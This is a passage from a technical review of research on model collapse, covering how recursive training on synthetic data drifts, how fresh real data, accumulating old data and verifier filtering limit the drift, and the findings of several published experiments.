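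Larger samples reduce the noise but not the bias b. In the earlier example with 100 weights, the first model's squared error was 0.1, and noise alone could never raise the error above 0.164. A bias with a squared length of 0.01, a tenth of the first model's error, would add 0.04 after ten rounds and 0.18 after 100, which is more than the noise contributes in total.

The slow growth also depends on equal batch sizes. In general, each round increases the drift by b times the new batch's share of all the data so far. If every batch doubles the total, that share is always one half, so the drift grows by b/2 per round, to 4.5b after ten rounds and 49.5b after 100. Batch sizes therefore matter a great deal when the bias repeats, although Turgeman and Tirer showed that they hardly matter for unbiased Gaussian models.

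The calculation assumes that b stays the same as the model changes. Some biases weaken as they take effect, so the drift levels off. For example, a filter against long texts eventually has none left to remove. Other smooth models should behave like the regression while the drift is small, because Barzilai and Shamir's proof uses an update of the same form.

### Whether more synthetic data can help

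Training each model on a larger sample from the previous model reduces the noise and might reduce some kinds of bias. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, worked out how fast the samples have to grow in a replace loop. If round t uses t^q times as many samples as the first, the variances of successive rounds for an unbiased estimator add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2^q + 1/3^q + …, which is finite whenever q is greater than 1. They prove that such growth keeps the model close to the truth for a wide class of unbiased estimators. With q = 1.1, the hundredth round uses about 158 times as many samples as the first.

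Many estimators have a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. If a sample of size n gives a bias of order 1/n^a, and round t uses about t^q samples, the biases add up like 1 + 1/2^(qa) + 1/3^(qa) + …, which is finite only if q is greater than 1/a. When a is 1 or more, this condition is no stricter than the one already needed to control the noise. This is often the case for maximum likelihood estimates, including the estimate of an exponential distribution's rate. When a is 1/2, q must be greater than 2, so the hundredth round needs more than 10,000 times as many samples as the first. Xu and colleagues prove that if the sample size grows more slowly than the condition requires, the model almost certainly ends up away from the truth.

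They note that no schedule of synthetic data can prevent collapse if the bias doesn't shrink at all as the sample size grows. Bias from a filter or a sampling setting usually doesn't shrink, because a larger batch is produced with the same filter or setting.

One of their simulations compares bias with noise of the same size. An unbiased estimator averages 100 of the 200 samples in each round. A biased one averages all 200 and then adds about 0.07 to every coordinate. Both have an expected squared error of 0.01 per coordinate in a single round. After 100 rounds of replacement, this error grows to 1 for the unbiased estimator and 50.5 for the biased one, nearly all of it from the bias.

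### Fresh real data limit the drift

Fresh real data pull the model back towards the truth. Suppose that a share ρ of each round's new data is fresh and real, and that the rest comes from the latest model with bias b. Let Dₖ be the expected distance from the true weights after round k. On average, a fit to the fresh real part alone would have a distance of zero, and a fit to the synthetic part alone would have a distance of Dₖ₋₁ + b. The new batch as a whole therefore averages (1 − ρ)(Dₖ₋₁ + b). Combining it with the k − 1 older batches gives

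Dₖ = [(k − 1)·Dₖ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(Dₖ₋₁ + b)] / k = Dₖ₋₁ + [(1 − ρ)b − ρ·Dₖ₋₁] / k.

The last bracket contains a push of (1 − ρ)b away from the truth and a pull of ρ·Dₖ₋₁ back towards it. The pull grows with the drift until the two are equal, at

D = b(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The drift starts at zero, and each round closes a fraction ρ/k of the remaining gap, so it approaches this limit without passing it.

| Fresh real share of new data | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | Limit |
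|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.9b | 4.2b | 6.5b | none |
| one tenth | 1.6b | 3.1b | 4.3b | 9b |
| one half | 0.65b | 0.89b | 0.96b | b |

If the developer keeps only the latest mixed batch, the rule becomes Dₖ = (1 − ρ)(Dₖ₋₁ + b). The drift approaches the same limit much sooner, so keeping old data slows the drift but does not change its limit, which depends on the share of fresh real data. When that share is one tenth, the drift is already 5.5b after ten rounds.

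Turgeman and Tirer found that, without bias, a Gaussian model converges to the truth even if only 1% of every batch is fresh real data. But if the same bias b is repeated in every round, the model's error approaches 99b with that 1% share.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers stop slightly before the last step because the calculation becomes numerically unstable there, so every image keeps a trace of noise even if the model has learned perfectly. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) proved in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that if every training round combines a share ρ of fresh real data with samples from the latest model, the output settles on a fixed mixture of blurred copies of the real data. A share ρ of the mixture has been blurred once, ρ(1 − ρ) twice, ρ(1 − ρ)² three times, and so on.

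The average item in this mixture has gone through 1/ρ passes. Any such model adds one pass, so the repeated training adds (1 − ρ)/ρ more, the same factor as in the regression loop. With one tenth fresh data (ρ = 0.1), the average is ten passes. As ρ approaches zero, the output becomes pure noise, and fine detail disappears long before coarse structure. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that the build-up disappears if developers stop closer to the last step in each successive round, provided that the models have no other errors.

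### How large the real share has to be

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, a 2026 paper, observes that theorists have done little work on training loops in which new real and synthetic data arrive together. Existing results seem to conflict on how much real data such a loop needs, partly because they concern different questions.

In 2023, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues studied a training loop that keeps the original real data and adds samples from the latest model only. They gave an early proof that the loop stays stable if the first model is good enough, the synthetic share is small enough, and each new model starts from its predecessor's parameters, which keeps the two models close. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the proofs for accumulated data confirm this. The result therefore does not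 show that collapse is inevitable once the share of real data goes to zero, although readers have sometimes taken it that way. Schaeffer and colleagues also considered the result remote from practice, because in 2025 they knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's parameters.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that any lasting share of synthetic data costs accuracy. They study a single regression on n examples, of which a fixed share p is synthetic. The synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. When there are many more examples than weights, the test error is approximately

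σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which disappears as n grows. The second term remains because the fit converges to a weighted average of the right and wrong rules. This average differs from the right rule by p times the distance c between the two rules, so the squared error is p²c². Beyond some point, more data from the same mixture no longer helps.

The lowest error the model can reach is proportional to the square of the synthetic share of the data. With 100 weights, a noise variance of 1 and c² = 1, which means quite poor synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.01 if 10% of the examples are synthetic. A model trained on real data alone would reach that error with 10,000 examples. If 1% are synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, which takes a million real examples to reach. The abstract is correct that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse in this sense, but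 a developer with far fewer than a million examples would hardly notice it.

Dohmatob and colleagues saw the same plateaus in small neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits. For text, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 2.2 million simple children's stories, had it write new continuations from the same beginnings, and mixed these with the originals. Even a moderate share of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected this to end in a plateau but did not observe one. The original stories also came from a language model, Mixtral, so the experiment shows how well a model imitates another model's writing when some of the examples are already imitations.

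They also tested whether synthetic data harms larger models less. When they trained only on synthetic stories, models with 18 and 24 layers did better than one with 12 layers on smaller datasets, but worse once the data exceeded about 30 billion tokens. Their theory likewise predicts that poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, though this can reverse when the model is very large relative to its dataset.

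### Why the two results are compatible

The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* is compatible with the π²/6 bound. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model with one trained on equally many real examples, and count any lasting shortfall as collapse. The π²/6 bound only limits the error to a fixed multiple of the first model's. In the regression example, the tenth accumulating model had about 15 times the error of one trained on ten real batches, but the error remains bounded. The same is true of the mixture, where p²c² can't exceed c².

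The two results also make different assumptions about the quality of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed while n grows. In the accumulate loop, the synthetic labels come from a model fitted to real data, so making every batch larger improves their accuracy and lowers the floor along with the sampling error. A fixed c² is the right assumption if the models that produce the data have a flaw that more data wouldn't correct, which is also when a bias repeats from round to round.

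### How to weight fresh real data

A developer who can tell real from synthetic data can weight them differently. In the single mixture that Dohmatob and colleagues study, the best weight for the synthetic part goes to zero as the data grow, so the developer might as well discard it. In a loop, the synthetic data can improve because each new model benefits from fresh real data before generating the next synthetic batch. If a share p of each round's n examples is synthetic, the error eventually settles at σ²d/(n(1 − p²)), which is 4σ²d/(3n) for an even mix.

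In their experiments, the loop still did worse than a model trained on the real half alone. It should do better according to the formula, since training on half the data would give 2 × σ²d/n. Five rounds may have been too few to remove the effect of poor initial synthetic data. The formula also assumes that each round's real data are new.

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, make that assumption explicit and calculate the best weights. In every round, the developer collects n new real points and draws m synthetic points from the latest model. All earlier data are gone, for instance because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep them. The developer estimates a mean by giving weight w to the average of the real points and 1 − w to the average of the synthetic ones. If Eₖ is the expected squared error after round k and σ² is the variance of the data,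 then

Eₖ = (1 − w)²·Eₖ₋₁ + w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²σ²/m.

The first term is the error that the synthetic points inherit from the previous model, and the other two are new sampling noise. Setting Eₖ equal to Eₖ₋₁ gives the long-run error, with r = n/m:

E = σ²/n × [w² + (1 − w)²·r] / (2w − w²).

The best constant weight is w = (√(r² + 4r) − r)/2. For equal amounts of real and synthetic data, this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With this best weight, the long-run error is exactly w × σ²/n. The table compares this weighting with simple pooling, which weights every point equally. In the table, an error of 1 is the error from the latest real batch alone.

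| Synthetic points per real point | Best weight on real data | Error with best weight | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

Pooling always has a larger error than the best weight. The difference is small when the amounts of real and synthetic data are equal, but the error is more than five times as large when there are 100 synthetic points for each real one. He and colleagues find the same best weight in large samples for logistic and Poisson regression, and for estimating a distribution without assuming its shape. When estimating a variance, the expected squared error grows without limit if the weight on the real data is below about 1/m.

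Synthetic data help in this loop because they carry information from earlier real data that the developer no longer has. Keeping the real data would be much better, since after ten rounds those points alone would give an error of 0.1 on the same scale, and the error would keep falling. With any constant weight, the error has a floor, which He and colleagues attribute to discarding old data. They show that weights chosen for a given number of rounds can come close to the accuracy of full storage if each round uses enough synthetic data.

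The formula for the best weight is derived for unbiased synthetic data. If each generation adds the same bias b, the weight w on real data plays the same role as the fresh share ρ, and the drift approaches b(1 − w)/w. With 100 synthetic points per real point, the drift approaches about 9.5b at the formula's weight and 100b with pooling. A developer who suspects a bias should therefore give the real data more weight than the formula gives.

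### How long collapse takes

A loop that is certain to collapse may still be safe for as many rounds as anyone will run. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, in the replace loop that only records word frequencies, the time until only one word is left is proportional to the sample size D times the entropy. With two equally common words and samples of 1,000 items, that time is about 1,400 rounds.

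The formula's dependence on D is correct, but its dependence on entropy is too strong when there are many outcomes. Every item in a new sample is a copy of an item in the previous one. If we trace all the items in a late round back through these copies, we reach a single ancestor after about 2D rounds on average, a standard result in population genetics. Those items are therefore identical, so total collapse takes at most about 2D rounds on average, however varied the original data were. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, 2D is very large, so total collapse is still no present threat.

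Xu and colleagues showed that serious losses come earlier by running a Gaussian replace loop 10,000 times with 100 points per round. The variance had fallen to 5% or less of its original value in about a tenth of the runs after 100 rounds, and in more than 70% after 500 rounds. They also calculated how often a later model is, by chance, more accurate than the first. When the models estimate a single mean from equal sample sizes, the second is closer to the truth about 35% of the time, so one successful round is weak evidence that a loop is healthy. The chance is always below one half, and it is less than one in 100,000 when the models estimate 100 independent means.

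Errors can also grow without limit and still be harmless in practice. A kernel density estimator places a small bell curve around every data point, so each round of sampling from it adds a little blur. Kazdan and colleagues proved that the estimator's loss can diverge, but, as Schaeffer and colleagues quote them, at "a rate so glacial that it doesn't pose a practical concern".

For a repeated bias, too, the number of rounds matters as much as the limit on the drift. A developer who trains two models a year completes 20 rounds in a decade. With equal batches and all old data kept, the drift is then 2.6b. It falls only to 2.1b if a tenth of the new data is fresh and real, and to 0.75b if half is. If each batch doubles the total and none of it is real, the drift reaches 9.5b. Over so few rounds, the size of b and the growth of synthetic data matter more than whether the drift has a limit, and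 the developer has to measure both.

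## Experiments with accumulated data

Proofs can show that the error has a limit, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is in a real neural network. Most of these experiments compare average test loss when each generation's data replaces the earlier data and when it is added to it. Accumulating data nearly always gives a lower loss. Fewer experiments have measured what happens to rare cases, or whether leaving out the synthetic data would have worked better.

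### Small language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues were the first to claim that accumulation avoids collapse in neural networks. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on TinyStories, a dataset of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. They trained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model started from scratch and went through its training set once. It then generated a new dataset as large as TinyStories, and the next model trained either on this dataset alone or on the original data plus every dataset generated so far.

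The table shows the validation loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 1.82 means a perplexity of about 6, and a loss of 2.91 means about 18.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 4, all synthetic, growing sets | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
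| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

The loss rose in every replace loop and fell slightly in every accumulate loop. As in the regression loop, larger training sets explain only part of the difference. For the 9-million-parameter model, training on growing but entirely synthetic sets closed about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, and the proportion was the same when the model trained on a fifth of the stories. Keeping the old data accounts for the other two thirds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also varied how long the first model trained, in case its poor output had caused the later damage, and found no qualitative difference.

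Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens when it generates text. At 1.0 it samples from the distribution it has learned, and at 0.3 it picks likely tokens far more often. A low temperature therefore introduces the same bias in every round. It severely degraded the model in the replace loop, where perplexity was about 19,000 by the tenth round, but made almost no difference in the accumulate loop by the fourth round.

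Four rounds are too few to rule out slow damage from such a bias, though. By the fourth round of the regression loop, random noise has done about two thirds of its eventual damage, but a repeated bias has caused only about a quarter of the drift it causes over 100 rounds.

The loss fell under accumulation, although the theory predicts a small rise, probably because the first model was undertrained. Each later model in an accumulate loop trains on more data and so takes more training steps. When training used a fifth of the stories, three passes over the same real data instead of one lowered the loss from 2.56 to 1.99, a larger drop than three extra batches of synthetic stories produced.

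The table also allows a rough comparison with training on real data alone. A model trained on one fifth of TinyStories and three synthetic batches of the same size reached 2.28. A model trained on all of TinyStories, which takes only a quarter more steps, reached 1.82. The synthetic stories helped, but much less than additional original stories did, so accumulation avoided runaway error but did not match training on real data alone.

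GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data in these experiments are also synthetic. The stories are simple and have a limited vocabulary, so they probably contain fewer rare words and patterns to lose than ordinary text. The experiments show that small models can keep imitating a fixed source, but they are weak evidence about whether models would preserve the variety of human writing.

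### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other kinds of data. They trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 examples of drug-like molecules. Over eight rounds, the test loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. When new data replaced old, the loss jumped in the first synthetic round and then rose little further, whereas the language models' loss rose steadily.

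The results for faces were less favourable. The model was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell curve, so that a random draw from that curve gives a new image. The researchers used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and generated 163,000 new faces per round. Under replacement, the model eventually produced essentially a single face. Under accumulation, the test error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories had disappeared.

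The same model could still rebuild glasses and hats when given a test photograph that contained them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that the codes for these details now occupied a smaller part of the bell curve, so random draws rarely landed there. This matters in a loop because the next model trains on the faces its predecessor generates, regardless of what that predecessor could rebuild.

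Language models can have the same problem, and a flat test loss under accumulation is little evidence against it. Suppose a model learned its accumulated training set perfectly after k equal rounds. Real stories make up 1/k of that set, so the model would give each one at least 1/k of its true probability, and its loss could rise by at most log k per story. In the hundredth round, that is 4.6 nats per story, or about 0.02 per token for a story of 200 tokens, yet 99% of what the model writes could be poor or repetitive.

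In 2023, Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues reported that another image model deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, this seems to have happened only when each synthetic batch was twice as large as all the data collected before it. At that rate, real data make up only about 1% of the training set after four synthetic batches. In the simple models, batches that large do serious damage only if a bias repeats, so the image model may have had such a bias. The dataset was also much smaller, which alone could explain the deterioration.

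### Larger models and a fixed training budget

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia, with about 12,500 examples per round. The loss on real test data rose over about ten rounds of replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. The 27-billion-parameter model is more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the TinyStories experiments. But fine-tuning changes a trained model only slightly, so the experiment tests recursive training at a late stage and not during pretraining, when a model gains most of its knowledge.

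They also ran the accumulate-subsample loop in five settings: Gaussians, kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss was higher than under plain accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

The error of an estimated mean should plateau. Each model now adds noise twice, when it trains on a random part of the pool and when it generates a finite batch, but pooling still divides both sources of noise by the round number. In large samples, the squared error approaches π²/2 − 2 (about 2.9) times that of the first model, compared with 1.6 times under plain accumulation. Dey and Donoho's simulations had suggested such a plateau but couldn't confirm it.

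### The number and the share of real examples

Subsampling reduces both the number and the share of real examples in each training set. To find out which matters more, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on HelpSteer2 and had it generate 100,000 responses. They discarded the responses longer than 512 tokens, which left 55,000. They then fine-tuned new copies of the model on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones.

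The first formula predicted the test loss of each mixture from the number of real examples n alone, using 1/√n because sampling error usually shrinks at that rate. Its R² was 0.59, meaning that it accounts for 59% of the variation in test loss between the mixtures. The logarithm of the share of real examples, used alone, gave an R² of 0.34. Each quantity improves the prediction when the other is already in the formula, with p-values below 10⁻²⁴.

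The two R² values don't show whether the number of real examples or their share of the mixture matters more, because both values depend on the mixtures chosen. A wider range of real counts would have made the number look more important. The values also can't be added together, because mixtures with more real examples tend to have a larger real share.

Adding some synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones, and almost always raised it when there were more. In the first case, the best number of synthetic examples was also about 1,024. The next number of real examples tested was 4,096, so the change could occur anywhere between 1,024 and 4,096. For a rough comparison, a model in the tenth round of an accumulate-subsample loop on HelpSteer2 would train on about 1,250 real examples.

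Kazdan and colleagues also report that purely real sets beat mixtures with ten times as many real examples. Their largest sets had 12,000, so this result can hold only for purely real sets of up to about 1,200 examples.

The synthetic responses probably help small datasets because the model that generated them appears to have trained on all of HelpSteer2, so they reflect thousands of real examples that the small mixtures leave out. A developer with only 128 real examples wouldn't have that information, because they would have to generate responses with a model trained on those 128.

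### When a random seed causes the collapse

Some of the fast collapse in published replace loops may come from the software that generates the text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces this to how researchers set the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Liu and Han used vLLM, a common program for running language models, which picks the next token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary and comparing it with the token's probability. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position, so a token with a favourable number appears at that position in many unrelated texts.

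If the next round uses the same seed, it favors the same tokens again, which training has already made more probable. Liu and Han tested this on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages in a replace loop. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. With one seed for all texts and all rounds, this share fell from about 0.98 to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three rounds in seven models. When each text had its own seed, it stayed at 0.98 or higher in all seven. They tried every combination on two models, and in both, either a new shared seed in each round or a separate fixed seed for each text was enough to prevent the fast loss through the third round.

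The slower damage remained without the repeated shared seed. Perplexity in five of the eight models rose by between a third and about 100% in three rounds. The other three became incoherent, and one produced mostly brackets and punctuation. These three models' share of unique sequences stayed high because their nonsensical outputs all differed, so even a direct measure of variety can fail to detect serious damage.

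Liu and Han also examined the code and data that Kazdan and colleagues had released. The sampling script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed and requested 64 texts for each. When Liu and Han ran this call with a stand-in model, every prompt produced the same 64 texts. In one round of the released data for the 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the rows contained texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. In a batch of 12,500 rows, those three quarters would contain only about 165 different texts.

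Duplication on this scale probably made the replace loop look worse than it was. It would also have made the accumulate loop's synthetic data worse, so if anything, that loop's stability is stronger evidence than it seemed. Liu and Han didn't measure the effect on either result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated their stories with vLLM, and Liu and Han didn't check whether those runs reused a seed.

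Most experiments follow a single line of models, each training on its predecessor's output, but text on the web comes from many models. Liu and Han also ran loops in which three models wrote into a shared pool and all trained on it. With a repeated shared seed, two of the three models in one group collapsed and filled much of the pool with repetitive text. With separate seeds, all three kept nearly all their variety. These loops still replaced the old data in every round, so they don't show how several models would affect one another if their output accumulated.

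Experiments also differ in whether each round restarts from the same base model or continues from the previous round's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) treats continuing as closer to real practice, though Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model built that way. The choice may not matter much. Liu and Han compared the two approaches on a single model and found the same variety and perplexity after three rounds, and both measures stayed level through the fifth.

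### Variety and rare cases

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, argues that a model can lose variety while its validation loss still looks healthy. He trained small language models on TinyStories and measured the entropy of their next-token predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts. Low entropy means a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The synthetic share of the training data rose from zero to 100% over the first four rounds and stayed there, so this loop did not accumulate data.

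Across five runs, entropy fell below half its original value in round 4 at the median, and perplexity rose permanently above five times its lowest value in round 6. Zhang concludes that falling entropy gives about two rounds' warning. But halving is a much smaller change than a fivefold increase, so some of that lead comes from the choice of thresholds. Round 4 was also the first round without any real data, so the data schedule may have determined the timing.

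His results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text are more convincing because they don't depend on thresholds. In one training loop the synthetic share again rose, and another loop kept 10% real text.

| Round | Rising synthetic share: entropy | Rising synthetic share: perplexity | 10% real text: entropy | 10% real text: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
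| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

With a rising synthetic share, perplexity in round 3 was still better than at the start, although entropy had fallen by 39%. With 10% real text, perplexity after ten rounds was slightly better than at the start, but entropy was 36% lower. Lower entropy isn't always damage, since a model that predicts better should also be more certain. Comparing entropy with the loss helps show whether that certainty is justified, because a well-calibrated model's average entropy equals its loss. At the start, entropy was 3.48 and the loss was 3.43. After ten rounds with 10% real text, entropy was 2.21 and the loss was 3.39. If the fixed prompts resemble the test text, the model had become overconfident, and its samples would be less varied than real text.

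Real data could repair much of the damage. Zhang took models from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one TinyStories run and trained them further on mixtures of real and synthetic text. With 10% real text and a full round of training, all four recovered to a perplexity of between 37 and 41. With 0.5% real text and a quarter of a round, the model from round 2 recovered to 64, but the one from round 8 recovered only to 124. Training loops that kept the synthetic share at 27% or 50% in every round did not collapse in any of five runs. The 27% loop ended with a slightly lower perplexity than the method Zhang proposes, which adjusts the share as entropy changes.

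Entropy measures overall variety and can't show which cases are disappearing. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) followed one rare category in a small image model. The real images were T-shirts and bags from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Bags were the rare category, at 20% of the real images. Each round used 72 fresh real images and 56 from the previous model. In some runs, they also slightly perturbed the codes from which the model produced its images.

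After six rounds with perturbation, the most typical bags, those a classifier had been surest about, had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Counting bags alone would not have revealed this loss, because the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. The perturbation had turned some T-shirts into images that looked slightly like bags, and typical bags into untypical ones. Without perturbation, the typical bags still fell to 82% of their share, even though more than half of each round's data were fresh and real.

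Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one round of training can predict such losses. They measured how a model's output depends on the number of rare examples in its training set, then used the resulting probabilities to calculate what would happen over six rounds. For nine of ten types of small model, the predicted risk of losing at least half of the typical rare cases was wrong by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampling method, the average error was 16.4 points, because it produced more outliers each round, a trend that couldn't be detected from a single round. The warning about counting categories probably applies to language models, but the percentages don't, because the experiments used tiny datasets, included no text and didn't accumulate old data.

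### Pretraining on mixtures of web and generated text

The largest controlled experiments cover a single round of training on model outputs. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web pages from the Common Crawl archive with three kinds of text generated by Mistral-7B, an existing open model: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, web pages turned into questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written around keywords taken from the web.

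The kind of synthetic text made a large difference. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, but a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster on large training budgets. Textbook chapters alone did notably worse than web pages. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30%, while the best share of textbook text was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

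A stronger generator didn't always help. Text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a 70-billion-parameter version was no better overall and was worse for the Wikipedia-style pages. Among the models trained on the text, larger ones tolerated less synthetic data, which fits the prediction by Dohmatob and colleagues that poor synthetic data often harm larger models more.

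Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that any share of synthetic data must reduce accuracy. They extrapolate that nearly every mixture would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. But the claim rests on a theorem that assumes the real training data come from the same distribution as the test data. In these experiments, the real data were unfiltered web pages, while the test data came from Wikipedia and various other sources. Neither the web pages nor the generated text matched the test data, and a mixture of two imperfect sources can be better than either alone. The theorem may still hold, but it doesn't apply to a developer who trains on raw web pages.

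The synthetic data in the successful mixtures also differs from that in the earlier loops. A rewritten page is based on an existing page and usually keeps much of its content, while a model that continues its own text has no such source. The textbook chapters, which were generated from keywords alone, gave results closer to what the collapse literature predicts. Kang and colleagues did not test a loop, in which later generators would rewrite pages that earlier generators had already rewritten.

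## Filtering synthetic samples with a verifier

In nearly all the training loops described so far, everything a model generated went into the next training set. Developers who generate training data on purpose usually filter it first. They run generated code, compare answers to maths problems with an answer key, or ask another model to judge the output, and then train only on what passes. Researchers use the term "verifier" for the person, program or model that decides what passes. A verifier can make later models better than the first because it can add information the first model lacked, whereas keeping old data only stops them from becoming much worse.

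### Why checking can be easier than generating

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a hard sudoku. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of gap in a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained it on 200,000 examples to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix (numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space). They counted a prediction as right if its relative error was below 1%.

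The model's single best guess was right for 20.2% of the matrices. Feng and colleagues then used beam search to produce 50 candidate answers per matrix. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was right for only 19.2%, so the model often produced a right answer without ranking it first.

Picking out the correct samples requires information from outside the model that generated them. This information might come from an answer key, running a program, or a second model trained on more data. Even a yes-or-no judgment on each sample adds some of it to the next training set.

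### How a filter changes the share of right answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. One verifier keeps 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Another shares the model's errors, so it can't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones and keeps 90% of both.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Kept by the independent verifier | 54 | 12 | 82% |
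| Kept by the verifier that shares the errors | 54 | 36 | 60% |

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the result. A verifier that kept 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would also reach 82%, but the developer would have to generate ten times as many answers.

If the next model is right 82% of the time and the verifier again keeps 30% of its wrong answers, the share of correct answers in the filtered data rises to 93%. This estimate is optimistic, because a verifier usually makes the same mistakes each time. If the next model repeats the 12 wrong answers that passed, the verifier will pass them again, and the share will stay at 82%.

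Feng and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a theorem about a simple classifier. Each item belongs to one of two classes, and its features follow one of two bell curves with the same shape and opposite centres. A model labels the items and gets a fraction p of the labels wrong. The verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correctly labelled items and a fraction ψ of the wrongly labelled ones, and a logistic regression trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the result depends on which side of a threshold the error rate falls:

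p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The new classifier always agrees with the best possible one if p is below p* and never does if p is above it. The classifier learns to match the majority of the kept labels, and p* is the point at which right and wrong labels are equally common among them, since (1 − p)φ is larger than pψ exactly when p is below p*.

For the independent verifier in the example, p* is 0.75. For the verifier that shares the model's errors, it is 0.5, the same as with no filter. For a perfect verifier, it is 1.

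The theorem also implies that the model in the example needs no verifier. Its error rate of 0.4 is already below 0.5, so a classifier trained on all its labels would be perfect. This is because the theorem treats wrong labels like random noise, which averages out over unlimited data. A real model tends to get the same kinds of question wrong every time, and more data doesn't average out those errors. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly object that errors in synthetic data come mostly from the generating model's inaccuracy, not from independent noise.

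In simulations with finite data, Feng and colleagues found no sudden switch, but a higher p* was still associated with a better classifier. When the verifier was weak, training on about 10,000 of the items it kept worked better than training on more, probably because a larger sample reproduces the verifier's mistakes more closely.

The threshold is useful as a measurement even where the theorem doesn't hold. A developer can count how many right and wrong outputs the verifier keeps from a sample with known answers, then calculate p* before training. For tasks without strictly right or wrong answers, Feng and colleagues replace correctness with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

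### Tests with matrices and news summaries

In the matrix task, Feng and colleagues controlled the verifier's reliability by choosing what share of wrong answers it kept along with all the correct ones. They then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million kept examples.

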